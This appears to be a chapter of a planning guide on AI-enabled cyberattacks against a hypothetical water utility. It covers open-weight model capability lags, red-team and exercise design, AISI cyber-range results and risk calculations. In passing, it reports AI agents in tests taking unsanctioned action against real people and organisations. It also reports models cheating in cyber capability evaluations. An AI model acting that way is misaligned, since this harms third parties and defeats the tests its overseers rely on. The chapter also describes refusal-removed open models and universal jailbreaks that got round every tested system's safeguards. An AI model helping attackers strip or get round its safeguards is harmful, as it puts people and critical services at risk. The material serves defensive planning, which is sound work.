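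Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker in a way that other planners could copy. This attacker has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do substantial further training. The researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods to find out what the most sophisticated people might achieve.

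OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged that o3 fell below its High threshold. The comparison therefore tested whether an attacker could make gpt-oss dangerous in absolute terms, and whether its release would add much to what people could already download.

In biology, the extra training helped considerably. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but usually by a small margin. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

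OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they altered gpt-oss but not the open-weight models they compared it with, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This probably made gpt-oss seem to add more danger than it did. Other limitations have the opposite effect, since a real attacker might have better data or give the model better tools. The researchers also warn that small increases from one release to the next could add up to a dangerous level.

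All of these models are now old, and the cybersecurity result is out of date. Wallace and colleagues traced most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge. Developers have since made models much better at long tasks. In AISI's 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 of a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The two sets of simulations differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a planner shouldn't rely on the 2025 failures.

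AISI did not try to get the most out of the models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Its results are newer than OpenAI's but reflect a less determined attacker. Planners need tests of a current model that someone has worked hard to alter.

The water group could not pay for millions of dollars of training, but it may not have to, because other people have published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. A scenario should therefore separate the cost of modifying a model from the cost of obtaining one that someone else has already modified.

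### How long will a restricted capability stay restricted?

The utility wants a plan that will last 18 months, because it needs that long to budget for, buy and install new equipment. If the staff assume that the group has the best open-weight model available today, that assumption will be out of date long before the 18 months are over.

Planners can estimate how capable future open-weight models will be from the lag between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index. In July, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

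Newer figures vary more. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measured the lag on a general index, counting back to the first public closed model with the same score. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on release, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind.

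Suppose a developer releases a restricted model on the day the utility's plan begins. If a comparable model becomes downloadable after a lag of *g* months, the attackers could have it for the remaining 18 − *g* months.

| Assumed lag | Basis | Share of the 18-month plan that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 months (89%) |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average and AISI's lower figure | 14 months (78%) |
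| 7 months | Upper figure from AISI and Barry | 11 months (61%) |
| 10 months | AISI's upper figure for 2025 | 8 months (44%) |

The exact lag doesn't matter much, because on every row the restricted capability becomes downloadable well before the plan ends. The staff could ignore that capability only if they expected a lag of more than 18 months. They should also allow for models that don't exist yet. With a lag of four months, an attacker in month 18 can download the equivalent of month 14's best closed model.

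AISI calls the gap "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses. Four to seven months is short for a utility. If new control equipment takes 18 months to install, staff can't wait for a restricted model to appear before ordering it.

A small group may have to wait longer to benefit from open-weight models, because the best ones require expensive hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. On that estimate, people with a good home computer could have today's frontier capability for at least the last six months of the plan.

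Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, provides a partial test of the calculation. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks and give only selected security partners access. Z.ai then released the weights to everyone. Fasano and colleagues regard GLM-5.3 as similarly capable to Mythos Preview, which would make the lag a little under five months. Barry's estimate is harder to reconcile with that lag. If he counted from the release of the weights, his estimate implies that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

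The two may differ because a model can build an exploit without help and still have a lower average across the many tasks in an index. Averages can also hide large differences. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A planner who knew only that open models were a few months behind might not expect such a gap.

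The choice of tests can also bias the estimate of the lag. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate gives eight months, which still leaves ten months of the utility's plan.

AISI warns that its tests covered only cyber capabilities and don't support inferences about other capabilities. Planners concerned with biological weapons therefore can't assume the same lag of four to seven months. Even within cybersecurity, AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag also depends on what a few companies choose to publish. It could grow quickly if Z.ai and its rivals stopped releasing weights, or disappear almost immediately if someone stole the weights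 of a leading closed model.

### What happened after the capability spread

The calculation gives a date for access, not for a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in April that if such capabilities spread beyond responsible hands, the fallout "could be severe". A few weeks before the October article, Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed.

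A surge of serious software flaws then came to light in what some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely defends his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may not be the right word for an expensive period of repairs. He points out that finding an exploit is only one step of an attack. Epoch AI's researchers had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for only about $1,000 each.

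Two months is too short to settle the argument, and defenders were the first to find many of the newly disclosed flaws. For the water utility, Lambert's point supports treating the group's access to AI separately from whether its attack succeeds, since the group would still lack knowledge of the plant.

### Running the scenario with and without safeguards

If planners always assume that attackers have an unrestricted model, every safeguard will look worthless, because they have already assumed that none of them stops anyone. A commentary in Lawfare comes close to this view, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to focus on securing their systems for a world in which everyone has such a model.

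That is good advice for a utility, which can't control what AI companies release. It also fits the nuclear planners' rule against counting existing defences. But it doesn't help a developer decide whether its safeguards are worth keeping, or a government decide whether to require them.

Planners can run the scenario twice, with the same people, money and target. In the first version, the attackers use a public AI service whose safeguards partly work, and in the second they have an equally capable model without safeguards. Suppose unsafe water reaches customers after twelve hours in the first version and six in the second. The utility's crew needs nine hours to take manual control, so its plan works only in the first version. The utility therefore depends on another company's safeguards until it trains the crew to take over in less than six hours.

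Suppose instead that the two times were seven hours and six hours. The crew would fail either way, so the safeguards would make no difference to this attack. They might still reduce the number of groups that could attempt it, which a scenario about one group can't show. A developer should also compare how many of the attackers on its list could carry out the attack in each version.

The staff should repeat the pair for a later date, such as month 12, using the models they expect to be downloadable by then. The group in the first version would probably switch to one of those models, which would shrink the difference between the two results. The safeguards would still be valuable, but only for a limited time. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, although finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone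 until it is fixed.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders, so both versions should specify which models the defenders can use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation because they misclassified it as an attack, CBS News reported. Hugging Face then turned to open-weight models. If the utility's plan relies on an AI model to help the crew understand an intrusion, the staff need to check beforehand that the model will answer their questions.

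## How do red teams and exercises test the assumptions?

The water utility's staff relied on judgment for many of their assumptions about the attackers' skills, money and access to AI, but they can check some of them if they choose a suitable test. Timing the crew on a Sunday shows how long people need to take manual control of the plant, but not whether a downloaded model could break into the control network.

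People use the word "red-teaming" for several kinds of test that answer different questions.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test of a model | Testers give the model a task or a simulated target, usually with its safeguards off | Whether the model can do the work | Whether defenders would stop it, and whether an attacker could get the same help |
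| Red-teaming of safeguards | Testers try to get help that the model should refuse | How much time and skill it takes to get round the safeguards | Whether that help is enough to cause harm |
| Live attack simulation | A red team attacks a working organisation within agreed limits | Whether staff notice the attack and contain it | Anything too dangerous or illegal to try |
| Tabletop exercise | Decision-makers talk through a scenario | Who decides what, and what information they lack | Whether the attack in the scenario is technically possible |

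A tabletop exercise can go smoothly even when its premise is false. In April 2026, the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond, and the players had to suggest existing AI tools that would help. The commander of Army Cyber Command came away with 19 points for improvement. But the scenario assumed the attacker's speed, so the discussion could not show whether that speed was realistic.

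One remedy is to base the tabletop on a technical test. *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* describes a service IBM sells that bases a client's crisis exercise on whatever IBM's attack team finds in the client's network. The utility could do the same on a small scale with the results of its last security test.

### Designing one exercise

The Sunday drill showed that the crew need nine hours after they get the phone call. The drill began with that call, so it didn't test how long the duty operator takes to make it. The staff had assumed, without writing it down, that the operator would call almost immediately.

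They design an exercise to decide whether the duty operator should be allowed to disconnect the control network without asking a manager. "Raising awareness of AI threats" would be a poor objective, because no result could count against it. The exercise tests the assumption that the operator will recognise within 30 minutes that the instruments are unreliable, and will then call the crew.

The red team can use only the people, money and time in the planning assumptions, and no inside knowledge of the plant. Its members are professionals who will probably know more than the group they play, so they have to explain where that group could have learned anything they use. They attack a training simulator while a second operator runs the real plant, and anyone can stop the exercise with an agreed phrase.

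If AI agents play the attackers, written rules are not enough to contain them, so the utility would have to cut the agents off from the internet and from its own systems. In 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Two umpires rule on whether each move would have worked and how long it would have taken. One knows the plant and the other comes from outside the utility, and neither reports to the manager whose plan is being tested. They record each ruling and the reason for it.

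They also release the timed events, which exercise planners call "injects":

- At 02:00, two readings of the same tank disagree.
- At 02:25, a customer complains about the taste of the water.
- At 02:50, a caller claiming to be a contractor offers an innocent explanation for the readings.
- At 03:30, a hospital asks whether its water is safe.

The main measure is the number of minutes between the first odd reading and the call to the crew. The staff set the pass mark beforehand. They also run a second night on which the cause is an ordinary broken sensor, because an operator who shuts down the network at every odd reading would pass the first night but cause needless outages afterwards. Several operators should take part, since one person's poor result is weak evidence.

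In the review afterwards, the umpires compare the red team's log with the operator's. Suppose the operator suspected the instruments within 20 minutes, then spent an hour and 40 minutes trying to reach a manager. The plan then takes eleven hours rather than nine, and the easiest improvement is a signed page authorizing the operator to act alone. The review should also cover what the red team wanted to try but couldn't, and whether any single ruling by the umpires decided the result.

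### The day after, then the day before

The utility's managers have different decisions to practise, such as what to tell the public and what to buy next year. RAND's "Day After" exercise method suits these decisions. RAND developed the method in the early 1990s, and Lawson traces its name to a 1983 television film about nuclear war.

The method has three steps. First, small groups play senior advisers in a crisis set some years ahead and have limited time to agree on their advice. Second, they advise again after the crisis has become much worse. Third, they return to the present, "the day before", and discuss what they would do now to prevent the crisis or soften it. The main purpose of the exercise is this last discussion, which in the 1996 cyber version was about which security research DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, should fund.

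The water utility's managers might spend the first hour of an exercise on the holiday weekend, when nobody is sure whether the readings are wrong, the second on the following day, when 300,000 people have no safe water, and the third on this year's budget.

By the end of an exercise, the players have just been through a vivid simulated disaster, and almost any precaution will seem worth its price. The staff could guard against this by asking a few managers who didn't play to rank the same proposals. If the players want a $2 million control system and those managers don't, the players may be responding more to the story than to the evidence.

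Larger exercises can show a utility how much outside help to expect. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes one that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, hosted for members of Congress and their staff. In the scenario, suspected Chinese hackers used AI to attack American ports, freight railways and airports during a crisis over Taiwan, and the players had to choose which networks to defend first. A water company that would not be among the first defended should plan to manage alone for a while.

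### Attacking a working bank

Financial regulators go further and have red teams attack banks' live systems. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms that regulators select to take such a test at least once every three years.

These tests are "threat-led", meaning they start from evidence about who would attack this particular bank. One team of specialists studies the likely attackers and writes the scenarios. A red team then carries out the scenarios over several months, and the EU rules require at least twelve weeks of active testing. A small control group inside the bank knows about the test, but the defenders don't. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses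 they found.

A red team that gets stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as a password that lets it skip to the next stage. A real attacker might have got through with another six months, and the bank still wants to know what would happen then. The report has to record the leg-up, because a red team that reached the payment system with the bank's help may not have been able to reach it alone.

The scenarios are based on evidence about known attackers, so they can lag behind attackers who have just acquired a better AI model. TIBER-EU allows for this with an optional forward-looking scenario, which could involve an attack run largely by AI agents.

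A water company can't safely let anyone attack a working treatment plant. It could run a live test on its office network and stop at the boundary of the control network, or build a copy to attack. NATO uses copies in its annual Cyber Coalition exercise. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that in the latest exercise, about 1,800 people from 34 countries spent seven days defending digital versions of their own national systems against NATO hackers. The Irish participants included 18 people from ESB, the country's main electricity company. One of the two Irish teams lost control for 10 to 15 minutes before recovering.

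That is good evidence about how people respond under pressure, but the newspaper found AI "oddly peripheral" to the action. The exercise tested how well staff coped with human attackers, so it did little to test the utility's assumptions about AI.

### When the umpires overrule the red team

In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game meant to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the US side could not intercept them, then launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. In the game, the attack sank sixteen American warships.

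The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. Later they restricted how Van Riper could use his air defences and told him not to attack some of the arriving troops. He gave up his command in protest and said the exercise had become scripted.

The controllers had a reasonable case for restoring the fleet. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing, and they would have learned nothing if the game had ended in the first few days. The commanders also described the game as an experiment, which can be stopped and restarted, and some people have questioned whether the missile attack was realistic. But the military's own report later acknowledged that the controllers had restricted the opposing force so much that the ending was scripted. The troops may have learned something from the later stages, but a victory under those restrictions was no evidence that the new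 ways of fighting worked.

Organisers can avoid much of this by keeping the test results separate from the training. If the utility's red team disables every tanker in the first ten minutes, the umpires can bring the tankers back so that the crew can practise using them, but they should still record in the log that the plan failed after ten minutes. The staff should also agree beforehand on the reasons umpires may overrule the attackers, and these should not include the managers losing.

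### The 32-step attack

The most detailed public results on AI-enabled attacks come from capability tests. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack runs from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached about step 11.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10. By the summer, the most capable models were finishing in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had finished in 1 of 10, according to UK AISI and CAISI's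 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The simulated company was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no staff or software defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI had deliberately built in a route to the goal. The models also started with access to the network, so the test didn't cover how an attacker gets in.

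AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is closer to the water plant because it includes industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about its industrial skills. In May, the newer version completed the simulation in 3 out of 10 attempts. Anyone who still assumed after the April test that AI can't handle industrial systems would have had to drop that assumption within weeks.

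In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder network, "Zero Energy", which had stronger security and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

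Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for alerts or responding to them. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. AISI disclosed this unplanned advantage and will correct it in future versions.

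Another tester got a less alarming result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had no success against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two testers' findings don't necessarily conflict, because the testers used different targets and each decided what "hardened" meant.

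Detection is the largest gap in this evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in March that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers left warning signs when the target had defences. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the December results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

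The utility's staff can therefore assume with some confidence that a leading model could take over their office network if it was already inside and nobody intervened. They would need their own exercise to learn whether somebody would intervene at two in the morning on a holiday weekend.

### What can ten attempts show?

Suppose testers run a model against a simulated plant 30 times and it fails every time. This sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with a fairly high success rate. If the model's true chance of success is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

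*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, testers can only say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 10%. A model that succeeds 9.5% of the time would still fail all 30 attempts in about one in twenty such tests. To bring the limit down to 1%, testers would need 299 attempts with no successes.

The same reasoning applies to AISI's results. The table gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence, calculated with the exact binomial method.

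| Test | Successes | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview in April, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview in May, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The ranges for April and May overlap a great deal. If two equally good versions had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance would split the nine at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time, so nobody could be sure from these figures that the newer version was better. The case for improvement is stronger because the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not.

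These ranges account only for chance variation between runs. Every run on Zero Energy had the same set-up error, which more runs would not have averaged out. Twelve attempts on one network also provide little evidence about a different network. Testers also need to check how the model achieved each success, since AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

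A low success rate matters more when the attacker can keep trying. The $3,000 that would pay for about 35 attempts at AISI's long simulated attack would give an attacker with a 9.5% chance each time a

1 − 0.905³⁵ ≈ 0.97,

or 97%, chance of at least one success. In reality, failed attempts can alert the defenders. If each failure had a 20% chance of ending the attack for good, the overall chance of success would drop to about 34%. Good monitoring could therefore protect the utility considerably even if it never stopped a first attempt, and that is another reason to include defenders in the test.

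### Attackers with more time than the testers

Testers often have less time than an attacker would. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about how the institute builds its simulations, the speaker says the institute often has only a short time to examine a model before release.

More time can reverse a red team's conclusion. In 2025, American testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They first judged the flaws useless to attackers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they then found a way to combine the flaws with another technique, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A report based on their first analysis would have been wrong, even though nobody had been careless.

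Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it reached the limit. Better software around the model, or a person steering it, could also raise the scores. A planner can reasonably treat the result of a capability test as the minimum a determined attacker could get from the model, if the attacker can obtain the same model without its safeguards and the test wasn't unrealistically easy.

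If the testers' budget is smaller than the assumed attacker's, the utility shouldn't use a failed attack to lower its assumptions about what an attacker could do. It could ask the testers for a graph of progress against time or money spent. The failure is more reassuring if the model stopped making progress halfway through the budget than if it was still making progress at the end.

### From red-team hours to a safety case

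An AI developer has to turn results like these into a decision about whether to release a model. One way is to write a safety case, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the simplest version, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of helping with a catastrophe. To support that claim, the developer needs many failed attempts by testers who tried hard. Once a model is capable, the developer has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

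*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how that second argument could work. Its attacker is a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help such a person would need. A red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how long each member takes. A separate team measures how much time an attacker loses to account bans.

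The developer puts these times into a model of the risk:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. In this model, safeguards work by making attempts take longer, so that more attackers give up before they succeed.

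A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there are four attempts a year. Without safeguards, an attacker who persists for 20 days has a 10% chance of success, and three-quarters of attackers would persist that long. That gives 4 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30 successes a year. If the red team finds that safeguards add 40 days, attackers need 60 days, and perhaps only a quarter would last. That gives 4 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.10 successes a year. If the same people would achieve 0.04 successes a year without AI assistance, the model's uplift is 0.06 successes a year. The developer multiplies this uplift by the damage from each success and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

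The estimated uplift depends heavily on the red team. If better testers had needed only 10 extra days, and half of the attackers would keep trying for 30 days in total, the uplift would be 0.16, more than two and a half times the earlier estimate. Clymer and colleagues therefore require testers who are more competent on average than the novices they represent, have at least the same resources and earn large sums if they succeed.

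Tests of real systems suggest that safeguards delay attackers less than one might hope. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Despite this roughly 40-fold improvement, AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. Several hours is a short delay for someone prepared to spend weeks, if the jailbreak then keeps working. Most of the delay would have to come from banning accounts and fixing each weakness quickly. The imaginary developer in the safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours.

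The developer also has to keep testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so the developer had enough time to respond, since the safety case allows one month for that.

They acknowledge that the numbers are highly uncertain and that the method doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or happen within days. The method also works only if the developer can still change or withdraw the model, so it doesn't cover the one the water group downloaded.

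## How does an attacker's speed enter the calculation?

The water utility's plan fails because the attackers need six hours and the crew need at least nine. Much of security planning likewise depends on defenders detecting and responding in less time than the attackers still need.

One version for computer networks, called time-based security, comes from the security writer Winn Schwartau, in *Time-based security explained* (1998). It is usually written

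P > D + R,

where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. A jeweller's window breaks at once, so P is zero. If the alarm takes one second and the thieves expect the police in 120, they have 121 seconds to steal what they can.

Schwartau argues that nobody knows how long a network's defences will hold, so the cautious choice is to set P to zero there too. The exposure, or the time an intruder has to do damage, is then D + R. In his example, software detects an intruder in ten seconds. Staff then need nine minutes to receive the alert, get to a computer and fix the problem, so the intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

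A zero is too pessimistic for the water plant because the attackers have to get through several stages, each of which takes time. Nuclear security planners have a way to count those stages.

### Detection that comes in time

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced a method that an analyst could run on a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. A simplified form of the calculation is

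P_I = Σ_i P_D(i) × P(T_i exceeds R) × Π_(j before i)(1 − P_D(j)).

P_I is the probability of interruption, the chance that the defenders detect the attack and respond before the attackers finish. P_D(i) is the chance of detection at stage i, T_i is the time the attackers still need after detection at that stage, and R is the response time. For each stage, the formula multiplies the chance of detection there by the chance that T_i exceeds R and the chance that the attack went undetected at every earlier stage. P_I is the sum of these products.

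The published model has two more features. Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, multiplies each detection probability by the chance that the alarm actually reaches the guards. Sasser also treats the times as uncertain, so guards who are too slow on average will sometimes arrive in time. If the attackers' remaining time exceeds the guards' response time by μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the guards arrive first is approximately

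1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.7μ/σ)).

In Sasser's example, saboteurs cross a fence and a yard, then break through two doors. A camera in the yard has a 30% chance of spotting them, a sensor on the outer door has a 97% chance, and alarms reach the guards 90% of the time. When the door sensor goes off, the saboteurs need another 3.6 minutes on average and the guards need 4, so the guards arrive first only about 13% of the time. The door sensor therefore adds only 0.08 to P_I despite its higher detection rate, while the camera adds 0.27, for a total of 0.352. Cutting the guards' time to three minutes raises P_I to about 0.88.

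Guards who arrive in time may still lose, so Sandia separately assesses whether they would defeat the attackers. The water utility can avoid this second calculation by counting R until the plant is running by hand, rather than until the first person reaches the gate.

### One attack at three speeds

In this invented case, the attack is slower than the one in the holiday scenario. Its four stages last 2, 8, 24 and 14 hours. The defenders have a 0.3 chance of detecting the attack at the end of each stage, and they need 6 hours to respond. All the times are fixed, so the stage at which they detect the attack determines whether they have enough time left to respond.

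The attackers still need 46 hours after the first stage, 38 after the second and 14 after the third. Detection at any of these points is early enough. At the end of the fourth stage the harm has already happened. The probability of interruption is therefore

P_I = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.66.

This equals 1 − 0.7³, or one minus the chance of three misses in a row. Now suppose AI speeds up every stage by the same factor.

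| Attackers' speed | Hours left after stages 1, 2 and 3 | Response time | Detections in time | P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46, 38, 14 | 6 hours | Stages 1, 2 and 3 | 0.66 |
| Three times | 15.3, 12.7, 4.7 | 6 hours | Stages 1 and 2 | 0.51 |
| Ten times | 4.6, 3.8, 1.4 | 6 hours | None | 0 |
| Ten times | 4.6, 3.8, 1.4 | 2 hours | Stages 1 and 2 | 0.51 |
| Ten times | 4.6, 3.8, 1.4 | 1 hour | Stages 1, 2 and 3 | 0.66 |

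Protection falls in steps as attackers get faster, because a detection point counts in full until the time left after it is shorter than the response time, and then not at all. With a six-hour response, the third point stops counting when the attackers reach about 2.3 times their original speed, the second at 6.3 times and the first at 7.7 times. Protection is therefore the same at six times the original speed as at three, but it is gone by eight. Because a plan can seem unaffected by faster attackers until it fails, the staff need to know how close the attackers are to the speed at which the next point stops counting.

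Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a training text from 2007, has an example with the same pattern. P_I is 0.6 for a response time of four, five or six minutes and zero at seven. An alarm on the inner door has a 90% chance of going off, but it doesn't raise P_I because the attackers then need only one more minute. When the times are uncertain, as in Sasser's version, P_I falls gradually as response time increases instead of dropping in steps.

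Sandia uses the term "critical detection point" for the last point at which detection still leaves defenders enough time to respond. Attackers do best to hide until they pass it and then to hurry. If the response takes six hours, attackers working at ten times the original speed face no such point, so they have no reason to hide. Some attacks run by AI are noisy, but this is less reassuring when attackers are that fast, because noise helps defenders only if they still have time to act on it.

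Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that the detectors work independently. If all three send their alarms through one server and succeed or fail together, the original 0.66 falls to 0.3. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) noted a related gap in older methods, which assessed physical and computer security separately and so missed attacks in which hackers disable a sensor before anyone approaches the fence.

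The other doubtful simplification is that every stage speeds up equally. If the last 14 hours were the time water takes to move through tanks and pipes, AI could not shorten them. Attackers who were ten times as fast in the first three stages would still face a P_I of 0.66.

The inputs also differ in quality. Sandia's analysts can take delay times from tests on doors and walls, but a water utility has no similar record of how long each stage of a cyberattack lasts. The text warns that its simplest model doesn't readily show that a site is *not* vulnerable, and it rates a site by the weakest path an attacker could take. The utility should likewise use the calculation to find which changes would make the plan fail.

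### What restores the protection

If the defenders can respond to the tenfold attackers in two hours, P_I is 0.51. Buying a nearly perfect detector for the third stage would raise the chance of detection there from 0.3 to 0.99, but P_I would stay at 0.51 because only 1.4 hours remain at that point. Raising the chance of detection at the first stage from 0.3 to 0.6 would increase P_I to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72.

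Delay also helps if it comes after a point where the attackers can be detected. *PPS Design*, training material from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, lists "delay after detection" as a principle. A barrier that the attackers pass before anyone could notice them only postpones the attack. At the water plant, managers could hold treated water in a tank for five hours and test it before release. If those five hours came after the third stage, the attackers who work ten times as fast would still need at least 6.4 hours to finish after each of the three detection points. P_I would return to 0.66 even with a six-hour response, provided that the attackers couldn't open the tank's valves through the same network.

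An exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* compares these measures at an imaginary reactor site. P_I starts at 0.54 with a response time of 146 seconds and rises to 0.88 when the response time is cut to 90 seconds. Adding two minutes of delay at the target then raises it to 0.99. Students next add a vibration sensor to the inner fence, and P_I stays at 0.99. The sensor might have looked more useful if they had added it first.

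P_I doesn't include recovery, which can determine how much harm an attack does. In the invented case, the tenfold attackers finish after 4.8 hours. Suppose the defenders take six hours to regain control once they detect the attack. If they detect it at the end of the first stage, 12 minutes in, customers receive unsafe water for 1.4 hours. This rises to 4.6 hours if they detect it at the end of the third stage, and to 6 hours at the end of the fourth. P_I is zero in all three cases. Late detection can't prevent this attack, but it can shorten it, and so can anything that helps the utility warn customers or restore clean settings sooner.

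### The cost of an automatic response

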